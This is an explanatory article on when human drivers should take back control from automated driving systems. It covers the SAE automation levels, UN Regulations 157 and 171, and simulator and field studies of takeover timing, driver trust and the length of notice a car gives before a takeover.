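# When human drivers should take over from automated control

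## What it means for a driver to take over

Cars that steer themselves and control their own speed can do so only on some roads and in some conditions, and many rely on a person the rest of the time. In a takeover, the driver takes back steering, braking or both from the automation. Researchers and regulators disagree about when this should happen and whether the driver or the car should decide.

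A car is travelling on a motorway at 130 km/h under automated control while the driver reads. Roadworks close the lane ahead. The automation can stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle in front, but it cannot change lanes, so it sounds a tone and lights an icon. The driver puts the book down, looks up, takes the wheel, works out what is going on and steers into the next lane. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, staged nearly this scene in a Daimler driving simulator. Their automated car drove at 130 km/h, or at 120 km/h behind a slower car. When the slower car pulled out to pass the roadworks, the automation detected them and warned the driver 12 seconds before reaching them.

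A takeover request is the car's warning that the driver must resume control. A non-driving task is anything the driver does instead of driving or watching the road, such as reading. The time budget is the time, for example 12 seconds, from the request until the car reaches the hazard or the limit of what the automation can handle.

### Who watches the road, and who is the fallback

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The levels differ in who watches the road and who must act as the fallback when the automation cannot continue. Takeovers matter most at Levels 2 and 3, and from Level 4 the car can operate without them.

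| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver | The driver |
| 3, conditional automation | The automation | The driver, when the car issues a request |
| 4, high automation | The automation | The automation |

In a Level 2 car, the driver in the example should not have been reading. They should have seen the cones and steered around them without waiting for a signal. In a Level 3 car, they may read but must respond to the request to take over. In a Level 4 car, they could ignore the request, because the car must be able to stop safely on its own. The plain-language explainer *Driving Automation Definitions* simplifies the distinction by treating anyone whom the design expects to pay attention as still driving.

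The levels describe the role the design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does. Someone who reads while using a Level 2 function is still the driver and is neglecting the job. The level also depends on which function is in use, so one car can operate at Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and at Level 2 an hour later.

Level 3 is unusual because drivers need not watch the road but must still be ready to take over. SAE International calls this state receptivity and compares it to being able to notice a fire alarm without watching it. A receptive driver notices a takeover request. They also notice a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, and should respond even without a request. They are not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. After a request, the automation must be able to keep driving for "at least several seconds", but SAE does not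 specify how many.

Some Level 3 cars can also stop by themselves if the driver does nothing, for instance where there is a clear hard shoulder. They are still Level 3 if they cannot do this everywhere within the conditions they were built for. A fallback that the car performs itself, such as slowing to a stop, is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane keeping at speeds up to 130 km/h, requires one whenever a driver fails to respond to a request to take over.

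### Operating limits

Automation below Level 5 is designed to work only on certain roads, at certain speeds and in certain weather. These limits are called its "operational design domain". One system may work only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, between good lane markings. Some systems can handle brief departures from these conditions. SAE International describes a Level 3 system that relies on visible lane lines. Over a short stretch of worn paint, it steers by a digital map or the vehicle ahead, and it issues a request for the driver to take over only when the lines stay hidden for longer.

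A car can foresee some of its limits. If the route leaves the motorway at a certain exit, the automation has that information from the start and can time its request accordingly. The United Nations treats roadworks differently, as an unplanned event, along with bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. For these the car must issue its request on detection, so the driver gets only as much notice as the sensors allow. (The regulation also covers systems that change lanes by themselves, and for such a car a closed lane need not be a limit.)

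If the sensors miss the closure altogether, the car drives on without asking the driver to take over. An automation failure with no warning or request is called a silent failure. At Level 2, the driver is the safeguard because they are supposed to be watching the road. At Level 3, the driver may not notice the failure either, since someone reading a book has no duty to look up, and a row of cones doesn't shake the car as a burst tyre does.

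### Requested and own-initiative takeovers

The driver in the opening example made a requested takeover. In an own-initiative takeover, the driver acts without a request. For example, the driver might see the cones before any request and steer, or brake because the car seems too close to a lorry. The United Nations requires that drivers be able to override automated lane keeping at any time. Steering overrides the system once it exceeds a set force and duration, a threshold meant to exclude accidental knocks. Braking overrides it when it slows the car more than the system is already doing.

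Takeovers that drivers start on their own initiative are harder to study. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and counted only takeovers that followed a request or a critical event on the road. When a driver takes over out of unease or impatience, researchers have no starting point from which to measure the takeover time, so most of the literature on takeover times leaves these drivers out.

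### Traded and shared control

So far, either the driver or the automation has been in control, and control has passed between them. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, call this traded control, in which human and machine do the same task at different times. They note that most advanced systems on the market work this way. Under shared control, the two do the same task at the same time. In cars, the main form is haptic shared control, in which driver and automation both apply force to the same steering wheel, so each can sense the other's force.

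The definition is narrower than the everyday word. A driver who steers while cruise control manages the speed is not sharing control in this sense, since the two are doing different tasks. A buzzer that sounds when the car drifts out of its lane does not qualify either, because it does no steering. Marcano and colleagues express the idea as a weighted sum:

u = λu_a + (1 − λ)u_d, with 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

Here u_d is the driver's input, u_a is the automation's command, and λ is the automation's share of authority. Traded control uses only λ = 1 and λ = 0, and a takeover is the jump from the first to the second. Shared control also uses the values in between, so authority can move gradually. The sum is literally true only of steer-by-wire cars, where software sits between the steering wheel and the road wheels. With an ordinary steering column, it only illustrates how the driver and the automation divide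 the effort. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, present this gradual movement as a way to avoid a weakness of Level 3, where a driver must suddenly take full control after doing nothing for some time.

### The timeline of a takeover

A requested takeover unfolds over a few seconds. *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) timed each stage in a simulator experiment. Participants sat in an automated car travelling at 120 km/h while doing a visually demanding task on a screen. The vehicle ahead then swerved, revealing a crash in their lane, and at the same moment a tone and an icon signalled them to take over. Half of the participants had a time budget of 5 seconds, and the rest had 7 seconds.

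Timing starts at the takeover request, or at the critical event if there is no request. The driver looks away from the screen, then at the road, and moves their hands to the wheel. They also have to build situation awareness, an understanding of the surrounding traffic and what it will do next, and choose between braking and changing lanes. Based on that choice, they make the first deliberate steering or pedal input. They then still have to finish the manoeuvre and return the car to stable driving.

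A driver taking over prepares physically and mentally at the same time, and the mental preparation seems to take longer. Zeeb and colleagues grouped 89 drivers by how they had divided their glances between the road and a secondary task. In an emergency takeover later in the drive, all the groups got their hands and feet into position about equally quickly, but the drivers with the riskiest glance patterns reacted later and more often did the wrong thing. Their delay must therefore have come from perceiving and deciding, at least in a situation that urgent.

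Studies differ on when a takeover ends. The international standard ISO 21959 measures takeover time until "the start of manual driving". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret that phrase in two ways. Some stop measuring at the first sign that the driver has physically returned to the driving task, such as a hand on the wheel or a press of a button. Others wait for the first conscious steering or braking. The choice can change the result by more than a second. When Gold and colleagues gave drivers 7 seconds to take over, the first deliberate braking came 3.1 seconds after the request on average. In a related experiment cited by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers given the same amount of time had their hands on the wheel after 1.8 seconds.

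It is also hard to decide when to start timing a takeover. If an obstacle comes into view three seconds before the request, researchers can't tell whether the driver responded to the obstacle or the request, and Zhang and colleagues excluded such studies from their analysis. But they accepted button presses as well as steering and braking as responses, so their pooled figures mix different end points.

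Takeover time here means the time from the takeover request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first deliberate input. An input counts as deliberate if the steering angle exceeds 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel. Gold and colleagues set these thresholds because they judged from their participants' data that smaller steering movements only steady the car and lighter braking hardly slows it. Liang and colleagues use the same definition.

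Crossing a threshold shows that the driver has acted, but not whether the action was a good one. Only a minority of the participants in *Take over!* looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had kept the neighbouring lane empty, but on a real motorway some of those lane changes could have ended in a collision. A takeover is timely if it comes early enough for the driver to complete the manoeuvre safely, and even a very short takeover time doesn't prove that by itself.

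### From seconds to metres

The time budget divides into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input, and the driver uses it to carry out the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues use the same identity for planning. A designer adds a preset buffer to the predicted takeover time to determine when the request should be made. If the driver takes two seconds longer than predicted, the buffer is two seconds shorter than planned.

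At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres every second, so a time budget of 7 seconds is about 253 metres of road and one of 10 seconds is about 361 metres. If the driver in the opening example takes 3 seconds to make the first deliberate input and the car holds its speed meanwhile, it travels 108 metres in that time. With a 7-second budget, 144 metres remain, and the driver must brake at a steady 4.5 m/s² to stop within that distance. This is not far below 5 m/s², the level above which the United Nations classes an automated system's own braking as an emergency manoeuvre. With a 10-second budget, 253 metres remain, and braking at 2.6 m/s² is enough. Changing lanes may take less road than stopping, but it requires a gap in the traffic, and the driver must have checked for one.

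Sensor range also limits how much time the driver has. A car that first detects the cones at 200 metres can give at most 5.5 seconds at this speed. The UN regulation permits the car to slow down as soon as it issues the request, which adds a little time.

### Four answers

One view is that drivers should take over whenever they judge it necessary, whether or not the car asks them to. Another is that the car should request a takeover a fixed number of seconds before it reaches its limits. Supporters of haptic shared control reply that control should never pass abruptly, because the driver and the automation can steer together. A fourth view is that the car should estimate how fast this particular driver can react at that moment, and hand over only when it expects the driver to react in time.

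These answers part on three questions of fact:

- How long do drivers need after a request? If nearly everyone needs about the same time, a fixed notice will do; if people differ widely, the case for estimating each driver's reaction grows.
- Do drivers catch failures that nobody announces? Leaving the decision to the driver is safe only if they do.
- What do a car's past failures on a particular road teach its driver? A driver who has learned where the automation goes wrong may step in before any request could come, and one who has learned the wrong lesson may step in needlessly or too late.

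## The driver decides when to intervene

In Level 2 cars, the driver already decides when to take over, and must do so when needed even if the car gives no warning. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), administered by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the conditions for approving such cars.

### The case for an attentive driver

The driver may notice a hazard before the car detects it. UNECE concedes that a Level 2 system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions", and a car can't request a takeover for a limit it hasn't detected. Manufacturers must therefore document any declared limit that their system can't detect, and convince the approval authority that the car is still safe. A watching driver can notice a roadworks sign, or a car drifting towards the lane line, and act without a request. Someone who has followed the traffic all along can also respond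 sooner, because they have already done much of the perceiving and deciding that delayed the slower drivers in the experiment by Zeeb and colleagues.

Responsibility also stays with one person, the driver. UNECE writes that because the system only assists, "there is no transfer in the driver's responsibility". After a crash, nobody has to work out whether a takeover request came in time or who was in charge when it came. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, contributed to the regulation and welcomed it on the terms that the driver is fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system.

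The regulation supports this with rules about the controls. Drivers must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms. If they brake harder than the system does, its speed control stops until they switch it on again. If they press the accelerator, speed control resumes by itself afterwards. Drivers must be able to correct anything the system does, including any failure, with time allowed for them to react.

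All this depends on a driver who pays attention, so the car has to check. It must monitor both hands and gaze. When the driver looks away from the road at more than 10 km/h, the warnings escalate. If each step comes as late as UNECE allows, the sequence runs as follows:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asks the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the request more intensely, with sound or vibration |
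| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take over without assistance |
| 18 seconds | Begins to bring the car to a stop |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 181 metres in 5 seconds and 650 metres in 18 seconds. A request is also triggered when the driver has had both hands off the wheel for 5 seconds, or for 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is still looking ahead. A driver who makes the car stop itself more than once cannot use the system for the rest of the trip.

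Cameras can track where a driver is looking, but UNECE acknowledges that they can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. It also warns that drivers are likely to trust a system more the better it works, and may supervise it less closely. A later section covers experiments on whether supervising drivers catch failures.

Manufacturers have pressed for cars that do more by themselves. Their main requests, listed in Bocharov's (2021) presentation on the UN rules, included hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the system starts on its own. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), a UN committee has since adopted a further series of amendments to Regulation 171. The draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a 02 series of amendments* (2026), covers manoeuvres that the car initiates away from motorways and during periods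 when it does not prompt the driver to hold the wheel. It also strengthens driver monitoring. The 2024 text already required the car to announce such a manoeuvre at least 3 seconds ahead where possible. In those 3 seconds the driver has to understand the planned manoeuvre and stop it if it is a bad one, which is harder than acting on one's own plan.

### Trust against self-confidence

An influential early account of what makes people take over from automation comes from process control. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could leave the pumps to the automation or control them by hand. Operators rated how much they trusted the automation and how confident they were in their own manual control. They tended to take over when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, and to leave it on when the reverse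 was true.

Applied to driving, this means that two people who trust a car equally little may behave differently. The one who feels skilled takes the wheel, and the one who feels unsure leaves the car to it. Neither feeling has to be accurate. A driver with too high an opinion of their own skill will interrupt a car that was coping well, and a driver who trusts the car too much will sit through a mistake. (How experience shifts trust belongs to a later section.)

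However, trust and self-confidence change more slowly than traffic does. They may explain why one driver intervenes more than another, but they do little to explain why a driver intervened at one exit and not at the previous one.

### Where drivers switch off cruise control

Field studies of adaptive cruise control can help show when drivers intervene, because people use the system on real roads and researchers can log the second at which they switch it off. The system holds a set speed and keeps a set time gap to the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers. It automates less than a Level 2 car does, so its drivers have more to keep them alert.

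In *Driving behavior interaction with ACC*, Viti, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2008) analysed a 2006 trial of adaptive cruise control in the Netherlands. Drivers usually switched the system off in non-critical situations. They braked lightly in 65% to 70% of cases, did not brake at all in 20% to 25%, and braked hard in only 5% to 10%. The researchers concluded that drivers took over to hold a constant speed in fairly dense traffic. That early system did not work below 30 km/h. Pereira and colleagues studied a newer one that worked down to a standstill, and found that 51% of deactivations happened as the car left the motorway.

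*Resuming manual control or not?* (Varotto, Farah and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed record. In the study, 23 BMW employees drove 35.5 km of motorway in Munich at peak hours, with instructions to use cruise control as they saw fit. None had been involved in developing the system. The analysis covered 23,568 seconds in which the system was on and another vehicle was ahead, excluding takeovers connected with lane changes. Drivers switched the system off 55 times and overrode it with the accelerator 106 times, or about one intervention every two and a half minutes.

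Varotto and colleagues treated every second as a choice between three options: leave the system on, switch it off, or press the accelerator. Each option i has a value V_i that depends on the situation and the driver, and its probability is

P(i) = exp(V_i) / [exp(V_on) + exp(V_off) + exp(V_accelerate)]

They set V_on to zero and estimated the rest from the data. Compared with an average situation, being within 1,600 metres of an exit made drivers 6.9 times as likely to switch the system off, and a vehicle about to cut in made them 5.8 times as likely to do so. Once a vehicle had cut in, they were 6.7 times as likely to press the accelerator. Some drivers were also more inclined than others to intervene in any way. The model estimated that a driver one standard deviation above the average in this inclination had about 2.4 times the odds of intervening in the same situation.

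The figure for vehicles about to cut in supports the claim that drivers anticipate trouble, but less firmly than it seems to, because the researchers could not observe what drivers expected. They instead used the vehicles that did cut in during the next 3 seconds and assumed that drivers had predicted them perfectly. The accelerator overrides have little to do with danger. Nearly half came within 7 seconds of the driver switching the system on, and three quarters came while the car was slowing down, so many of these drivers probably wanted to go faster.

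The group then recast the same choices in terms of felt risk. In this later model, each driver accepts a certain range of risk and difficulty:

lower limit ≤ felt risk ≤ upper limit

The driver leaves cruise control alone inside the range and resumes manual control or changes the set speed outside it. The driver would slow down or switch cruise control off above the upper limit, and speed up below the lower one. The limits differ between drivers, and for the same driver from one moment to the next. This single explanation covers both why an anxious driver taps the brake and why an impatient driver presses the accelerator, which a comparison of trust with self-confidence doesn't easily do.

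The risk a driver feels corresponds to measurable quantities. *ACC design for safety and fuel efficiency* (2020) builds on earlier findings that drivers have natural limits for the time gap to the car ahead and for the time to collision, which is the distance to that car divided by the closing speed. Past those limits, drivers are likely to brake. The paper also suggests that the limits may shift with the driver's goals, so a gap the driver accepted yesterday may not be acceptable today.

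### Distrust that builds up

A driver may also put up with the car's habits for a while and then lose patience. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, use a model of this process that Lee, of the pasteurisation studies, had developed with Kamaraj. While the automation is in control, the driver's distrust changes in steps of a tenth of a second:

E(t) = E(t − 1) + d·U(t) + α·ε(t)

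- E(t) is the distrust that has built up by time t. Its starting value, E(0), is higher for someone who gets into the car already suspicious.
- U(t) is the mismatch between how the car drives and how this driver would drive.
- d is the drift rate, or how fast a given mismatch turns into distrust.
- ε(t) is random noise, and α (set at 0.1) scales it.
- The driver takes over as soon as E(t) exceeds a personal threshold, E^T.

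The mismatch is a weighted sum of three parts: the difference between the car's following distance and the driver's own, the difference between the car's speed relative to the vehicle ahead and the driver's own relative speed, and how late the car is running for its target arrival time. The researchers normalise each part to a common scale, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a driver's distrust starts at 5, with a threshold of 50 and a drift rate of 1, and the mismatch stays at 0.2. Without noise, distrust rises by 0.2 per step and reaches the threshold after 225 steps, or 22.5 seconds. If the mismatch were 0.1, the driver would take over after 45 seconds. Noise makes the takeover come a little earlier or later, so the same driver may interrupt the same car at different moments.

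Because no part of the mismatch can be negative, the equation doesn't allow a driver to regain trust in the car. Distrust stays the same, rather than falling, when the car drives exactly as the driver would. The equation also leaves out danger, so it would have to represent both braking for a pedestrian and tiring of following a slow lorry as differences in driving style.

To fit the model, Zhong and colleagues recruited 48 people for a driving simulator. Each drove a three-minute route by hand, then with a cautious and an aggressive automated style, and could switch the automation on or off with a button. A vehicle ahead slowed down and sped up again before roadworks. Participants earned a cash bonus for arriving within three minutes without breaking traffic laws. The researchers counted 34 takeovers in 48 automated runs, 19 from the cautious style and 15 from the aggressive one. Many came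 between 30 and 50 seconds into the run, as traffic recovered from the slowdown. Because of the bonus, some participants probably took over to save time, and they might have left the automation on in an ordinary commute. Drivers' initial suspicion had little influence on whether they intervened.

The researchers then trained a controller to cause fewer takeovers. It learned by trial and error in simulation, with penalties for driving unlike the human driver, amplifying speed changes in the traffic, colliding and exceeding 60 mph. Across 2,000 simulated drives, it caused more than 12% fewer takeovers than the automation from the experiment, and 30% fewer than a controller calibrated on real automated vehicles. When takeovers occurred, the change of control was smoother.

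No person has driven with this controller. The researchers tested it on simulated drivers that followed the same distrust equation used to train it, with different parameter values. The test therefore shows that the training worked, but not that real drivers build up distrust in this way. Zhong and colleagues say they target only unnecessary takeovers, but their equation doesn't distinguish these from necessary ones. A car that drives the way its driver likes might also make that driver less alert when something is wrong.

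### Intervening too late and intervening needlessly

A driver who chooses when to intervene may do so too late to complete the manoeuvre safely, or needlessly, when the automation would have managed safely alone. Drivers who act on weaker signs of danger will make fewer late interventions but more needless ones, so they can't avoid both errors just by being more or less cautious.

Even a short delay in braking can cause a serious collision. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs 81 metres to stop when braking hard at 8 m/s². If the driver starts braking 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, only 0.6 seconds too late, the car hits it at about 67 km/h. Cruise control seems to make this error more likely. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, drivers came upon a vehicle standing in their motorway lane, and both regular users of the system and newcomers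 had a higher risk of collision with cruise control than without it. How much they trusted the system made no difference to what they did, which is a problem for any explanation based mainly on trust.

Drivers distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones to some extent. Xiong and Boyle, as reported by Varotto and colleagues, studied moments when cruise control slowed the car by itself. Drivers took over by braking in 56% of near-crashes, 42% of less serious conflicts and 7% of low-risk cases. In the other 44% of near-crashes, drivers left the braking to the system, and some may have judged correctly that this would be enough, since near-crashes by definition don't end in a crash.

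Needless interventions do less harm each time, but they are frequent. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate that, in everyday driving, drivers take over on their own initiative once every four miles. In their simulator, drivers often slowed sharply after taking over and fell behind where the automation would have kept them. The researchers put 29 of these takeovers into a simulation with five human-driven cars following, and ran it 3,000 times with the takeover and 3,000 times without. With the takeover, the first car strayed further from its steady speed, and the disturbance grew faster from each car to the next. In dense traffic, a small slowdown can grow into a stop-and-go wave, which delays drivers and can lead to rear-end collisions. Real takeovers don't always open a gap, though. In the field trial behind *Driver behavior analysis during ACC activation and deactivation*, the distance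 to the car ahead shrank after drivers deactivated cruise control by braking.

### What overriding the car is worth to the driver

Under Regulation 171, a car may also propose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and wait for the driver to confirm it. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, examined how well people decide when to follow such suggestions. They first asked 315 people in China to rate the outcomes on a scale from −10 to 10, taking both safety and time into account. In one scenario, a car at a junction suggests either avoiding a possible oncoming vehicle or driving on. Assuming that the suggestion was correct, people gave these average ratings:

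| | Car suggests avoiding | Car suggests driving on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver avoids | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver drives on | −3.96 | 2.77 |

In the table, failing to avoid a real danger scores −3.96, while avoiding a danger that isn't there still scores slightly above zero.

Real suggestions are sometimes wrong. If p is the probability that the car is right, the expected gain of a choice is

p × (rating if the car is right) + (1 − p) × (rating if the car is wrong)

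If the car suggests driving on and is right 90% of the time, driving on is worth 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10 and avoiding is worth 0.78, so the driver should follow the suggestion. At 60% accuracy, driving on is worth 0.08 and avoiding is worth 2.38, so the driver should override it. The driver should follow a suggestion to drive on only if the car is right more than 79% of the time. A suggestion to avoid is worth following if the car is right more than 21% of the time, so on these ratings the driver needs much more confidence in the car to drive on than to avoid a possible danger.

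The researchers call the total from a participant's actual choices the achieved gain, and the total from the best possible choices the optimal perceived gain. In a first experiment, 54 people watched automated drives on a monitor and chose by pressing a key, with no time limit. They took 3.5 seconds on average, and their achieved gain fell 15.4% short of the optimum. In a second experiment, also with 54 people, the car was right 90% of the time and participants had to decide by a deadline. The shortfall was 24.4% with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% with half a second. Under time pressure, participants accepted the car's decision more often in the collision scenario and chose the safer option more often when deciding whether to overtake or which route to take.

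So an attentive driver with several seconds to decide weighs the car's advice fairly well, while a hurried one uses a simple rule. That supports leaving the timing to drivers mainly where they notice trouble early. The participants only had to press a key, and the drive paused until they did, so the times include no steering or braking. The optimum is also based on average ratings from the earlier survey, so someone who cares unusually little about saving time would appear to decide badly. The ratings cover only what a choice is worth to the driver, so avoiding an imaginary danger may score 0.25 even if it makes a series of cars behind brake.

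## The car asks and gives fixed notice

Leaving the timing to drivers works only while they pay attention, and people tend to watch a machine less closely the better it performs. In a test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues (2018), drivers supervised a nearly faultless Level 2 system for 30 minutes. The car ahead then swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car, and about a third of the drivers hit it. Those who crashed said they had expected their own car to deal with it. Yet they had heard before the drive what the system couldn't do and which conflicts would require them to act, according to *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022).

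At Level 3 the car monitors the road, so drivers can read or work. They become responsible again when the car asks them to take over. The car therefore has to detect when it is reaching its limits. The United Nations requires automated lane keeping systems to recognise every situation in which the driver must take back control, whereas a Level 2 car may leave some of them for the driver to spot.

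### The sequence in Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 turns this idea into law for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation originally limited automated driving to 60 km/h. Cars may now drive themselves at up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h they must be able to change lanes while bringing themselves to a stop.

Before it issues any takeover request, the car must keep checking that the driver is available to take over. It needs at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as a blink, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Without them, it warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. It also issues a request if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second. If a manufacturer uses these limits in full,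 a driver could be unavailable for 45 seconds before the request comes. Level 2 cars must react much sooner when the driver looks away, because they depend on the driver the whole time.

The United Nations sets three rules for when the request must come. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it must come on detection. If the system develops a fault that keeps it from meeting the regulation, the request must follow immediately. After that, the same limits apply to every driver:

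| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with sound or vibration, and shuts off films or games on its screens | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensifies the signal and adds vibration if there was none | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 361 m |
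| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

For those first 10 seconds, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless something blocks its path. During the minimal risk manoeuvre, it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². The car tries to stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. Once it has stopped, the driver can't use the automation again until they restart the engine. After a severe failure, the car may skip the 10 seconds and begin to stop at once.

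The driver can end the sequence by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel also works, but only if the car confirms that the driver is paying attention, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. The car is not then allowed to switch to a lower level of continuous assistance, because the driver might not realise that the car was still partly in control. It may fade out its steering support gradually, though.

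For planned events, these limits imply a minimum time budget. If the car holds its speed v for 10 seconds and then brakes at a steady rate a, the budget in seconds is

time budget = 10 + v / (2a)

This comes to 14.5 seconds at 130 km/h with braking of 4 m/s². It drops to 12.1 seconds at 60 km/h with the same braking, and rises to 19 seconds at 130 km/h with gentler braking of 2 m/s².

No such minimum exists for unplanned events. At 130 km/h, a car that detects roadworks 200 metres ahead would reach them in 5.5 seconds, so it can't give 10 seconds' notice. The United Nations therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself for a blocked lane. To stop within 200 metres, it would need to brake at a steady 3.3 m/s² from the moment of detection. But in most of the experiments below, the automation did nothing about the hazard, so only the driver could prevent a collision.

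### Short notice in the simulator

Gold and colleagues compared drivers given 5 or 7 seconds' notice to take over with people who had been driving manually. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, the drivers given 7 seconds began to steer 1.47 seconds later than manual drivers, and those given 5 seconds began 0.86 seconds later. Drivers coming out of automation also strayed from their lane or produced accelerations two to three times as high as those of manual drivers. The drivers with more time seem to have used some of it before acting. That isn't necessarily bad, because a review by Liang and colleagues found that short notice leads to quick but poor takeovers.

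*The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness* (Tan and Zhang, 2022) summarises other studies that varied the notice to find out how much drivers had understood by the time they acted. On a congested motorway, drivers given 2.8 seconds managed more takeovers than drivers given 1.5 or 2.2 seconds. Two studies that tried 4 to 12 seconds found that after 8 seconds drivers noticed stationary hidden hazards about as often as people driving manually. When some of the hazards were moving, drivers noticed fewer of them.

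An experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests why movement matters. They showed people video clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Clips longer than 7 to 12 seconds did not help people place the cars more accurately, but their judgement of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who only has to brake for an obstacle can do so knowing just where the cars are, but a driver changing lanes also needs to know how fast the car behind is approaching.

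### Asking before the hazard appears

In most simulator studies the request and the hazard arrived together, so drivers had to put down a phone and take the wheel with the danger already in front of them. Pipkorn and colleagues separated the request from the hazard. They used a Volvo on a rural test track, with a researcher in the back seat who drove with a hidden second steering wheel and pedals. Participants believed the car was driving itself, and they could read or use a phone or tablet. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved around a stationary balloon car that was then 3 seconds away. Victor and colleagues had used the same situation.

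One group received the request 9 seconds before reaching the balloon car and another 18 seconds before. To take over, they had to press two steering-wheel buttons for 0.6 seconds. A third group drove with adaptive cruise control, steered for themselves and received no request. The analysis covered 48 people:

| | Request 9 seconds ahead | Request 18 seconds ahead | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
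| Hands on the wheel after the request | 2.7 s | 2.7 s | – |
| Automation switched off after the request | 4.4 s | 5.0 s | – |
| Noticed the balloon car before the swerve | 6 of 17 | 12 of 16 | 15 of 15 |
| Began steering before reaching the balloon car | 2.5 s | 3.2 s | 2.8 s |

Nobody crashed. Drivers needed about the same time to get ready whichever request they received, so they had nearly all of the extra notice left to look at the road. Pooled simulator results, covered in the later section on takeover times, had predicted a much larger delay with longer notice.

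The layout of the track favoured the early request. The balloon car was visible over a crest from about 11 to 8 seconds before the test car reached it, and then the vehicle ahead hid it. Drivers with 18 seconds' notice usually looked up in time to see it. Drivers with 9 seconds' notice took 3.4 seconds on average to look forward, so most missed it. On a straight road with no early view of the hazard, the extra 9 seconds might have helped less.

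Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the early group's quicker steering to precautionary braking. Their speed records fit this explanation, since only the early group slowed down before the obstacle. But in their results section they report that more drivers braked before swerving in the late group than in the early group, which contradicts the explanation.

Three drivers in the early group needed 10 seconds or more to switch the automation off. Two of them missed the buttons or released them too soon. The third had both feet on the seat and was using a phone and a notebook. The researchers think that with only 9 seconds these three would have responded too late or crashed. Under Regulation 157 the car could have begun slowing to a stop before they took over, which would have been inconvenient but far safer than carrying on at speed.

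The comparison with Victor and colleagues supports Level 3, though less strongly than the crash counts suggest. About a third of drivers crashed while supervising, and none did after a request. However, the cruise-control drivers all avoided the balloon car without a request. They were steering throughout, so they had no reason to expect the car to steer for them. Either receiving a request or keeping part of the driving may be enough to make clear who has to act. In addition, all the participants worked for Volvo, and the track had no other traffic.

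### Planned exits

The car can give much longer notice of a motorway exit because it has the route from the start. Tan and Zhang tested 12 lengths of notice between 6 and 60 seconds in an online experiment. Thirty people played a number puzzle on their phones while a recorded automated drive ran on their computers. When asked to take over, they pressed the space bar as soon as they felt able to leave the motorway safely. The video then froze, and they answered 12 questions about their own car and two nearby vehicles.

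On average, participants answered 64% of the questions correctly with 6 seconds' notice, 84% with 16 seconds, 75% with 30 seconds and 67% with 60 seconds. The more notice they had, the longer they waited to take over, and this delay was still growing at 60 seconds. Participants missed the exit in 35 of the 360 trials. Long notice also made distances harder to judge. Participants misjudged how far away the exit had been by an average of 42 metres with 6 seconds' notice and 306 metres with 60 seconds' notice, though the exit was at least ten times as far away with the longer notice.

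The researchers recommend 16 to 30 seconds, or 25 to 30 if the driver's workload, trust and feeling of readiness also count. The peak at 16 seconds may not be exact. Six of the notice lengths always came with an exit-only lane and the other six with a ramp branching off a through lane, so the road may account for part of the difference between neighbouring lengths. Pressing a space bar is also much easier than steering onto a ramp.

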